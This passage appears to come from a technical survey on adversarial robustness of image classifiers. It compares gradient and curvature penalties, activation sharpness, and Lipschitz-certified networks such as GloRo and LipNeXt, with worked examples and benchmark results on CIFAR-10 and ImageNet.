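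These tests make masking on the scale seen with logit squeezing unlikely, but they don't include an attack designed for the gradient penalty. The training recipe uses label smoothing and weight decay, which both discourage very large logits and so may help prevent the masking that such logits cause.

Single-step adversarial training matches the gradient penalty to first order and takes only four passes per batch, but on Swin-B it suffered catastrophic overfitting after 43 epochs. By epoch 57, it had 52% accuracy against single-step attacks but only 9.78% against 100-step PGD. The network trained with the gradient penalty never collapsed, and it was already 0.8 points more accurate under a ten-step attack just before the single-step network failed.

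### What happens away from the training image

The remaining gap fits the old objection that the penalty controls the loss only close to the original image. At unaltered ImageNet images, the two robust networks' input gradients have the same average 2-norm, 0.31, and their losses curve about equally. But as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from an image towards its attacked copy, the gradient, curvature and loss all grew faster in the penalised network. For random changes within the budget, a measure of how far the loss departs from a straight line was also 2.3 times as large for the penalised network as for min-max training. Penalties on curvature try to control this departure. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to clean images.

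They looked for other distinguishing features of the min-max network that a better penalty might copy. Its gradients were especially small in the green colour channel, so they doubled the penalty on green, but both clean and robust accuracy fell slightly. Evaluating the penalty at images with random noise added helped a little, raising robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. Training the min-max network briefly with the penalty evaluated at adversarial images gave 56.49%, slightly more than min-max training alone, but this requires the search for adversarial images that the penalty was meant to avoid.

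### Gradients that follow edges

Robust networks have smaller gradients, and those gradients also look more like the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the size of the loss gradient at each pixel with the strength of the image's edges there, both on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was −0.44 for the ordinary network and +0.57 for both robust networks. An ordinary network therefore tends to be more sensitive in flat regions, such as a clear sky, where the image contains little information.

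To test whether this pattern causes robustness or is only a by-product, they trained a Swin-B to have edge-aligned gradients, without penalising gradient size. Their edge map is the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical rates of change at each pixel. The training objective rewards a high cosine similarity between this map and the gradient of one class's logit. They pick the class at random, favouring likely ones. ART had pursued a similar goal by aligning gradients with the image itself, but this method doesn't need ART's inner search.

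The model reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The AutoAttack accuracy is 62% of what min-max training achieved, which is surprisingly high for an objective that ignores the length of the gradient.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that resemblance to the image directly causes robustness, but two of their failed experiments complicate this. When they aligned the gradient of the loss instead of a logit, the cosine similarity never improved. When they aligned a map of the gradient's absolute values, training succeeded and the map followed the image's edges, yet the network wasn't robust. Its gradients flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, which taking absolute values hides. An edge-like map is therefore not enough for robustness. The successful version also had smooth gradients, which may account for some of its robustness.

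### How sharply an activation should bend

If a kink is harmful, one might expect the gentlest activation to be best. Min-max training doesn't bear this out. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply an activation bends, which they measured by its largest second derivative. One of their three families is

u / (1 + e^{−αu})

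where α sets the sharpness and the largest second derivative is α/2. With α = 1 this is SiLU, also known as Swish, and as α grows it approaches ReLU. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three forms of adversarial training, including TRADES, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. It peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10.

For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the best activation had a value of 7 (α = 14) and gave 54.79% robust accuracy, although it never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.02. GELU, with a value of 0.8, gave 51.69%, ReLU gave 51.37%, and Swish, with a value of 0.5, gave 48.08%. Swish (also called SiLU) did worse than ReLU here but better in the ImageNet experiment with min-max training, so the ranking also depends on the dataset and the training recipe. Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so small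 differences are unreliable.

Yu and colleagues' explanation concerns how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. In networks trained without attacks, they found the least curvature in the same range of activation sharpness, 4 to 10. A gradient penalty also depends on curvature with respect to the input, which could favour a gentler activation. A sharper activation brings the network closer to ReLU, where exact double backpropagation failed, and makes the gradient at one point less accurate for predicting the loss nearby. Yu and colleagues didn't train with a gradient penalty, so the best sharpness for that method is still unknown.

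## What do curvature and sensitive-direction penalties add?

An input-gradient penalty measures the slope of the loss at a training image, so it misses any curvature between that image and the edge of the perturbation budget. Several later penalties also measure this curvature. Some still search for the worst point, but with fewer steps than min-max training, and others compare gradients or losses at a few nearby points. A method from August 2026 finds the network's sensitive directions from its activations, without using input gradients.

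### The second-order term

A closer approximation of the loss adds a term for curvature:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·g + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the input gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the loss bends upwards along δ, the last term is positive and the first-order estimate is too low.

In the one-layer model used earlier, the correct class has a score of 1.5 and an attack lowers it by 3ε. The second derivative of the logistic loss at that score is 0.149, so the curvature term is ½ × 0.149 × (3ε)² = 0.671ε².

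| Budget ε | First-order estimate | With curvature term | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.256 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.643 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 | 0.749 | 1.420 | 1.701 |

The curvature term removes about 70% of the error at the largest budget. The rest comes from third and higher derivatives.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how curvature affects the smallest harmful change. Let c be the rise in loss that makes the prediction wrong, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the strongest upward curvature in any direction. A change of ℓ2 length r raises the quadratic approximation by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr². A harmful change must raise it by c, so its length is at least

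r = (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

Suppose ‖g‖ and c are both 1. Without curvature, the smallest harmful change has length 1. With ν = 4, the formula gives 0.5, so an attacker may need only half the distance even though the loss and gradient at the image are the same. The formula relies on a quadratic approximation, and the network's real loss can rise faster, so 0.5 is not a certified radius.

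The same paper reports that training on adversarial examples greatly reduces curvature, and that simple attacks then work almost as well as elaborate ones. At a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 38.0% accuracy under a single-step attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on adversarial examples, its accuracy was 61.0% under the single-step attack and 56.9% under PGD.

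### Bounding the departure from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the bend without assuming that the loss is quadratic. Their measure is the largest gap between the loss and its linear estimate anywhere in the budget:

γ = max_δ | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·g |

To turn this into a bound, add and subtract δ·g:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δ·g + [ ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·g ]

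The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and the bracket is never larger than γ. For every allowed change, therefore,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·g| + γ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, |δ·g| is at most ε‖g‖₁, so the worst-case loss is at most ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ. The first two terms are the first-order estimate, and γ bounds the error in that estimate, as ω(ε) did in Finlay and Oberman's condition.

The bound still holds in the earlier example where tenfold weights reduced the gradient penalty almost to zero. At ε = 0.6, γ is about 3.05 in that example because almost all of the worst-case loss is a departure from the flat linear estimate. The bound can be loose, however, because it also counts departures where the loss falls below its linear estimate, and these do no harm.

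Finding γ exactly is as hard as finding the worst-case loss. Qin and colleagues approximate it with PGD, so a low value in training guarantees nothing. Their method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR), minimises

ℓ(x) + λγ + μ|δ̂·g|

where δ̂ is the change with the largest departure that PGD finds. The last term can be smaller than ε‖g‖₁, because δ̂ need not point along the steepest slope. Even with a perfect search and λ = μ = 1, the objective can therefore be lower than the worst-case loss.

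With cross-entropy, a small γ also limits the slope. The loss levels off as the probability of the correct class, p_y, approaches 1, so near a confident correct prediction it can't be both steep and straight. Qin and colleagues derive

|δ·g| ≤ √( (2/p_y) · (γ + e) )

where e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If p_y is 0.8, γ is 0.01 and e is negligible, the slope term is at most 0.16. In principle, then, γ could be the only penalty. In experiments, dropping the slope term lowered robust accuracy from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

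### A shorter search

LLR can use a short search because a nearly linear loss is easy to maximise. If the loss were exactly linear, one step would find the worst change. On ImageNet at 4/255, Qin and colleagues used two PGD steps for LLR and 30 for min-max training. Training on 128 Google TPU cores took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with min-max training. LLR had higher robust accuracy (47.0% against 39.7%) and higher clean accuracy (72.7% against 69.2%), though they measured these accuracies on only 1,000 test images.

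LLR lost its advantage at 16/255. It needed ten steps, its robust accuracy was 6.1% compared with 6.3%, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower. Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large for the task, since some attacks at that size erase objects or add faint new ones to the background.

On CIFAR-10, LLR also used ten steps, so its benefit there was higher accuracy under attack. Against an attack that tried every wrong class in turn, a wide network reached 51.13% accuracy with LLR, 49.48% with TRADES and 48.79% with min-max training.

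In Qin and colleagues' comparison, LLR reached 44.50% on CIFAR-10 with two search steps, while two-step min-max training ended at 0.0%. But in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a smaller network with two ordinary PGD steps and measured 48.43%. They credit a better step size, a different learning-rate schedule and plain sign-based steps in the search. The two papers used different attacks, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion estimate that this accounts for only about one point. The failure of two-step training in the earlier comparison therefore reflects Qin and colleagues' settings at least as much as the short search.

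### Curvature from differences of gradients

Curvature regularisation (CURE), which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed, has no iterative search. They wanted to make all the eigenvalues of H small. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 rows and columns, but nobody has to build it, because the sum of its squared eigenvalues equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z. Two gradients are enough to estimate Hz:

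Hz ≈ ( ∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x) ) / h

Averaging over many directions would be slow, and most directions have little curvature. CURE uses only one, the sign of the input gradient scaled to unit length. This choice has some support in measurements. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 in an adversarially fine-tuned one, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The penalty is

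‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

The step h has to be long enough to cross the kinks in a ReLU network, because the gradients of its logits change only there.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE for 20 epochs to normally trained networks and described the result as comparable to adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including later tests by Qin and colleagues with an attack that targets every wrong class.

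| Test | CURE | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 18-layer network | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| Original paper, wide network | 41.4 | 45.8 |
| Later test, published models | 37.57 | 44.54 |
| Later test, retrained models | 45.43 | 48.79 |

CURE trails in every row, by between 3 and 7 points. On SVHN at 12/255, it trailed 28.4% to 33%. Its robustness does seem real, because raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker than PGD. The retrained models used a smooth version of ReLU, but Qin and colleagues attribute most of the models' improvement to the learning-rate schedule.

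### Keeping single-step training stable

Andriushchenko and Flammarion use curvature for a different purpose. They keep adversarial training but search with a single gradient step, which finds the worst change exactly if the gradient is constant throughout the budget. To check this condition, they measure the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. When one CIFAR-10 network suffered catastrophic overfitting, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Their penalty, GradAlign, pushes it back towards 1:

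1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) )

where η is uniform random noise within the budget. You and Lee list single-step training with this penalty as FGSM-GA.

GradAlign can't replace adversarial examples. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used it with ordinary training, robustness hardly improved, perhaps because GradAlign ignores changes in the gradient's length. In the one-layer model, the gradient never changes direction, so GradAlign is zero however large the weights are. CURE also penalises changes in length. As an attack lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.2, the slope of the logistic loss steepens from 0.182 to 0.231, and CURE penalises the difference multiplied by the weights.

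Combined with single-step training, GradAlign reached 47.58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 50.04% for ten-step PGD. At 16/255 it reached 28.88%, compared with 33.24% for PGD, while single-step training alone fell to zero. Adding CURE to single-step training gave 47.25% at 8/255 and 25.38% at 16/255. A squared gradient penalty gave 46.69% at 8/255 but only 13.64% at 16/255, where results varied widely from run to run. GradAlign makes single-step training about three times as slow because it needs double backpropagation.

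Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, removed that cost by comparing losses instead of gradients. Their method, ELLE, picks two random points a and b in the budget and a third point on the line between them. If the loss is linear, its value at the third point is the weighted average of its values at the other two. The penalty is the squared difference:

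( ℓ((1−α)a + αb) − (1−α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b) )²

For a smooth loss, the difference inside the brackets is approximately −½α(1−α) times the second derivative along b − a. In the one-layer model, two points with scores of 1.2 and 1.8 have losses of 0.263 and 0.153, and their midpoint has a loss of 0.201. The midpoint's loss is 0.0067 below the average of the other two, which matches the formula.

ELLE needs three extra forward passes, and more memory to hold them, but no second derivatives with respect to the input. Training took 6.3 minutes, compared with 5.1 for plain single-step training and 15.9 for GradAlign. A variant, ELLE-A, turns the penalty on only when the measured difference is unusually large, then gradually reduces it. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, in percent.

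| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | 43.60 | 18.25 |
| GradAlign | 44.66 | 17.46 |
| ELLE | 42.78 | 18.28 |
| ELLE-A | 44.32 | 18.03 |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.95 | 24.77 |

The penalties perform similarly, and all score more than six points below ten-step PGD at the larger budget. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested a version of LLR that used a random point instead of one found by search, so its lower scores are not evidence against the original method.

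ELLE is most useful when single-step training would otherwise collapse. N-FGSM is a single-step method that starts from strong random noise. In a 200-epoch run on a wide network with perturbations of 26/255, it ended with 0% accuracy under PGD, while ELLE ended with 14.25%. At 8/255, N-FGSM didn't collapse and was more accurate than ELLE, with 41.86% against 39.41%.

Curvature may not fully explain these collapses. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports, from experiments on a simple network, that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent them but isn't necessary.

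*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), the newest work in this line, measures curvature with almost no extra computation. It takes the cosine similarity between the gradient that produced the attack and the gradient at the attacked image, most of which is already computed for the weight update. In one CIFAR-10 run, this cosine and GradAlign's both began to fall about 50 batches before single-step and PGD accuracy visibly separated, while ELLE's measure changed later. *SORA* uses a related measure of linearity to adjust the size of the attack step instead of adding a penalty.

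### Sensitive directions without input gradients

All the methods above except ELLE's penalty differentiate the loss with respect to the input, and ELLE still uses an input gradient to make its adversarial examples. Johnson and Rim take the information from the activation pattern, the record of which ReLUs are on and which are off. With the constant bias terms left out, a ReLU network multiplies its input by

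F = W_L Σ_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ Σ_1 W_1

Each W is a layer's weight matrix, and each Σ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. If a small change to the input switches off one unit, F loses the product of a column, which gives the unit's effect on each logit, and a row, which gives each pixel's effect on the unit. This product has rank one, so it responds to a single direction in the input and moves the output along a single line.

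Johnson and Rim's low-rank Householder expansion describes all the ReLUs in a layer with one such term. Let z be the values that enter the ReLUs and |z| the same values without their minus signs. Then ReLU(z) = ½(z + |z|). Going from z to |z| is a mirror reflection, which the Householder matrix I − 2vvᵀ performs if v is the unit vector along z − |z|. Substituting this gives

ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z = z − (v·z)v

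For z = (3, −4, −3), v is (0, −0.8, −0.6) and v·z is 5. Subtracting 5v = (0, −4, −3) from z leaves (3, 0, 0).

If we make this replacement in every layer and multiply out, we get 2^{L−1} terms. One contains no v and is the network without its ReLUs. The others each have rank one, and because they share the same few vectors, their sum has rank at most L − 1. At a given image, the part of the network that comes from its ReLUs therefore responds to at most L − 1 input directions, however many pixels the image has.

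Each input direction has a matching shift in the logits. To compute the shift φ_ℓ for layer ℓ, Johnson and Rim take the difference that the ReLUs make, ReLU(z_ℓ) − z_ℓ, and pass it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out. This requires only forward calculations. The training objective adds the penalty

Σ_ℓ L( f(x) + sφ_ℓ, ŷ )

where f(x) stands for the logits, L for the cross-entropy, ŷ for the network's own prediction on the unaltered image, and s for a random number between −1 and 1. The penalty is high when a shift along φ_ℓ would undermine the prediction. It contains no altered image and no perturbation budget, so it doesn't estimate the worst-case loss at any particular ε. The directions also don't depend on the label. They show where the output is sensitive, which is not always where the nearest wrong class lies.

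### Results on MNIST

Johnson and Rim tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, for which the expansion gives seven directions in a space of 784 pixels. They set the attack budget as a fraction of each image's ℓ2 length, which averages about 9.2, so a budget of 0.1 allows a change of length about 0.92 on average. At that budget, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of images against the undefended network. Removing the part of each harmful change that lay along the seven directions reduced this to 9.20%, while removing the part along seven random directions reduced it only to 25.42%.

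The directions therefore matter to most successful attacks, but simply moving images along them is a poor substitute for an attack. Moving images straight along them by up to three times that budget succeeded only 7.79% of the time, compared with 1.88% for random directions.

For the training comparison, the min-max networks trained at a relative budget of 0.075. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

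| Relative ℓ2 budget | Undefended | Householder penalty | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.48 | 99.53 | 99.43 | 99.46 |
| 0.02 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| 0.05 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 97.93 | 98.10 |
| 0.10 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
| 0.15 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

Johnson and Rim stress that the penalty matches three-step training up to a budget of 0.02, but any defence has little to gain at that budget. Even the undefended network has 98.63% accuracy there, only 34 images in 10,000 behind the penalised one. The larger budgets are more informative. At 0.15, the penalised network is 15.7 points behind 40-step training and 12.2 behind three-step training, though it achieves nearly four-fifths of three-step training's improvement over the undefended network. It does much worse under ℓ∞ attacks, which none of the networks had trained against. At an ℓ∞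 budget of 0.15, its accuracy was 12.57%, against 38.42% for three-step training and 47.76% for 40-step training.

The decline at larger budgets is consistent with the method's expansion, which describes the network for one activation pattern, since a larger change to the image switches more units on or off. Gradient masking seems a less likely cause of the robustness at small budgets, because at a budget of 0.075 a direct attack reduced accuracy to 94.94%, while adversarial examples from a second penalised network left it at 97.28%.

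An epoch took 12.7 seconds, equivalent to 2.8 PGD steps. That is 8.7 times as fast as 40-step training but only about 5% faster than three-step training, which produced more robust networks at every budget above 0.02. The timing excludes model selection, in which Johnson and Rim trained from 25 random starting points and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. Each additional ReLU layer adds a direction to compute, so the speed advantage over three-step training may disappear in deeper networks. Johnson and Rim have tested the method only on MNIST, and it provides no certificate at any budget.

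## What smallest harmful input change can a Lipschitz limit guarantee?

A limit on a network's Lipschitz constant can prove that a prediction is safe, whereas the penalties so far only make the network less sensitive near its training images. If the logits never move more than K times as far as the input, a large enough margin rules out every harmful change up to a known distance, including changes that no current attack would find. The proof takes one forward pass, but it is hard to build an accurate network whose K is both small and known.

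### From margin to certified radius

Suppose that a change δ to the input moves the logits by Δ, and that for every input and every change

‖Δ‖₂ ≤ K‖δ‖₂

A correct prediction survives any logit movement shorter than margin/√2. Since the movement is at most K‖δ‖₂, the prediction can't change as long as

‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 · K)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved this result. With a margin of 1 and K = 1, the certified radius is 0.707. An input change of that length moves the logits by at most 0.707. At worst, this lowers the correct logit by 0.5 and raises the next-highest logit by 0.5, making them equal. Researchers usually test ℓ2 certificates at 36/255, or about 0.141, so this prediction is guaranteed not to change within five times the usual distance. At K = 1, a margin of 0.2 is enough to pass the usual test.

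Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 can make an attack fail, but it doesn't change this radius, because the margin and K grow by the same factor. *LiST* (2026) points out that a larger radius requires raising the margins and lowering K at the same time.

The formula is conservative because it uses the same bound for every pair of classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues give a sharper version for networks that end in a linear layer. Let w_y and w_j be that layer's weights for the correct class and a rival, and let K′ be the Lipschitz limit for all the layers before it. The gap between the two logits then changes by at most K′‖w_y − w_j‖₂ per unit of input change. For a two-class network with weights of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), this bound is 0.63K′, whereas √2 · K is 1.90K′, so the sharper version triples the certified radius.

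A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this work, notes that a classifier's confidently wrong predictions also get certificates. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least the stated budget.

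### Why the gradient at one point is not enough

The gap-ratio estimate behind logit squeezing resembles this formula, but it divides by a gradient measured at a single image, which can miss steeper slopes elsewhere. For a smooth function with one output, the Lipschitz constant on a convex region is the largest gradient norm in the region, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. The earlier ReLU unit with input u = 100x − 1 has a slope of zero at x = 0, but its Lipschitz constant of 100 allows for an output increase of up to 3 when x rises by 0.03.

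Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, yet a change of length 0.07 was enough to reach the decision boundary. A network with K = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, thirty times smaller, but its certified radius was about 0.24, so the image was safe at more than three times the distance.

### Computing a valid limit

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers, as Goujon (2026) recalls in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The constant for ReLU is 1.

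Power iteration estimates the spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and then by the transpose of W, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. Weights change little from one training step to the next, so one iteration per step is enough if each step starts from the previous step's vector. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

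They also measured how loose the product is. In an ordinary MNIST network, it was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, although an attack needed a median change of 0.97 to fool the network. When they included K in the training loss, the factor of 40 fell to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. The product is therefore a workable way to certify a network only if the network was trained to keep it small.

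Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, gives tighter limits by considering all the layers together. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note that the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of activation units, so doubling the units requires eight times as much. They reduce the computation by splitting the problem into one condition per layer. But the best solution to each condition is the square of that layer's spectral norm, so the resulting limit is again the product of the layers' spectral norms.

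### Penalties on the weights

Most designs aim for K = 1 by keeping every layer's constant at or below 1. Cisse and colleagues took this approach in *Parseval Networks* (2017), using a penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards orthogonality:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty replaces each stretching factor s of the matrix with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over four steps, a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Only a few such steps are practical per weight update, so the matrices end up only approximately orthogonal.

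Residual networks need another adjustment because each block adds its input to the output of its layers, so the Lipschitz constants of the skip connection and the layers add up. If both are 1, the block's constant can reach 2, and the limit for ten blocks is 1,024. Parseval networks keep the limit at 1 by taking a weighted average instead of a sum.

Penalising the weights was not enough to make networks robust. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained 16-layer networks on SVHN and attacked them with ℓ2 input changes of three sizes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

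| Size of change | Weight decay | Parseval penalty | Spectral-norm penalty | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.31 | 98.30 | 98.27 | 96.38 |
| 0.2 | 72.38 | 71.35 | 73.66 | 86.90 |
| 0.5 | 20.98 | 17.92 | 20.35 | 55.11 |
| 1.0 | 2.02 | 0.94 | 1.39 | 17.69 |

The Parseval and spectral-norm penalties did about as well as weight decay, which discourages large weights. Tsuzuku and colleagues explain that neither penalty enlarges the margin, and that batch normalisation, which rescales each channel after a layer, can undo the limits on the weights. Their own method accounts for both problems, but the median certified radius of their network was only about 0.029, far below the sizes in the table, so most of its measured robustness was unproven.

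### Orthogonal layers and activations that keep length

Dividing a weight matrix by its spectral norm guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but the matrix can still greatly shrink signals in some directions. A signal halved by each of ten layers ends up at about a thousandth of its original size, and the margin shrinks with it. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve length in every direction. They also make the product of the layer constants equal the true Lipschitz constant of the linear part of the network, since no layer stretches one direction more than another.

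Many methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it into an orthogonal one. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has zeros on its diagonal and a and −a off it, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a. Every θ satisfies the limit, but training has to compute the conversion in every forward pass and differentiate it in every backward pass. For convolutions, several methods also have to apply a Fourier transform in each layer.

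The activation function matters too. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it can shrink it by setting negative values to zero. MinMax sorts its inputs in pairs, turning (−2, 1) into (1, −2), which preserves the vector's length. The absolute value also preserves length.

### A loss with a "not robust" class

A network with Lipschitz constant K = 1 can still have margins close to zero, and the radii it certifies are then valid but too small to be useful, so the loss also has to enlarge the margins. In Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 · K · ε to the logit of every incorrect class before computing the cross-entropy. The correct logit then has to exceed the others by the margin required to certify radius ε.

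Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turned the requirement into an extra class. Their GloRo networks have one more output, ⊥, which means "not robust". In its simplest form, its logit is

z_⊥ = max_{j≠p} z_j + √2 · K · ε

where p is the class with the highest ordinary logit. If z_p is larger than z_⊥, the margin exceeds √2 · K · ε and no change within ε can alter the prediction. Otherwise the network outputs ⊥ and declines to classify the image. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the outputs, and ⊥ is never the correct answer.

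The logits are again 3, 1 and 0, with the first class correct and ε = 36/255. If K is 15, the logit of ⊥ is 1 + 2.995 = 3.995, which exceeds 3, and the loss is 1.36. If training reduces K to 5 without changing the logits, the logit of ⊥ drops to 1.998, the prediction becomes certified and the loss falls to 0.44. Raising the margin also lowers the loss. Whenever the loss is below ln 2, the correct class has more than half the probability, so its logit exceeds that of ⊥ and the prediction is certified, provided that K is a valid limit. Training therefore never has to search for a harmful change.

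On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, GloRo reached 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy. Accuracy under a PGD attack was 69.2%, so the true robust accuracy is between 58.4% and 69.2%. The computed K was 15.8, compared with more than ten million for an ordinary network, and the steepest slope that Leino and colleagues could find was 11.0. If 11.0 were the true constant, certified accuracy would be about 64%. Even without the search, training took about an hour and a half (800 epochs of 6.9 seconds), compared with under four minutes for ordinary training (115 epochs of 1.8 seconds).

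Later losses distribute the margin more carefully. EMMA sets a separate offset for each class, so the network needs the full radius only against competing classes that are close. Another loss reduces the reward for images that already exceed the required margin, which leaves more of the network's capacity for other images.

### LipNeXt and billion-parameter networks

For years, networks with Lipschitz limits stopped improving as they grew. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, blame the cost of keeping matrices orthogonal, and they removed much of it by optimising directly on the set of orthogonal matrices. An ordinary gradient step would leave this set. LipNeXt instead multiplies each weight matrix X by a small rotation:

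X ← X · exp(A)

A comes from the gradient and satisfies Aᵀ = −A, which makes exp(A) orthogonal. The product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the layer's Lipschitz constant stays at 1.

Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, so LipNeXt approximates it as I + A + ½A² when the learning rate is low and A is therefore small. For a rotation by 0.03 radians in two dimensions, this approximation lengthens vectors by a factor of about 1.0000001. Such errors could build up over many steps, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per epoch. The update needs at most five additional matrix multiplications.

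The method works for square matrices but not for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions and moves information across the image by shifting a quarter of the channels by one position, some in each of four directions. Hu and colleagues argue that a convolution on one channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. This is true for the small kernels that networks normally use, but not for every kernel as wide as the image. For example, on a ring of three pixels, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserve distances. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

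The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at three ℓ2 budgets, in percent. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and the generated images come from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
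| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 with generated images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks on ImageNet for a budget of 1. The largest reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% certified accuracy for LiResNet, an earlier design.

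On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 without generated images rose from GloRo's 58.4% in 2021 to 64.3% in 2022, 70.6% in 2025 and 73.2% with LipNeXt. On ImageNet, size alone accounts for less of the result than it might seem. BRONet, a 2025 design with 86 million parameters, reached 40.7% at 36/255 when trained on generated images, half a point behind a 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained without them. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 0.9 points.

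Larger networks can also lose certified accuracy on small datasets. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by two points but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting. More data helps. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about five points.

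### When a certificate is wrong

The certificate is proved for exact arithmetic, so rounding errors in a deployed network can invalidate it. Power iteration can also invalidate it because it approaches the spectral norm from below. If it stops early, K is too small and the certified radius is too large. This does little harm during training, but the final certificate needs a limit from a fully converged calculation or from a method that approaches the norm from above.

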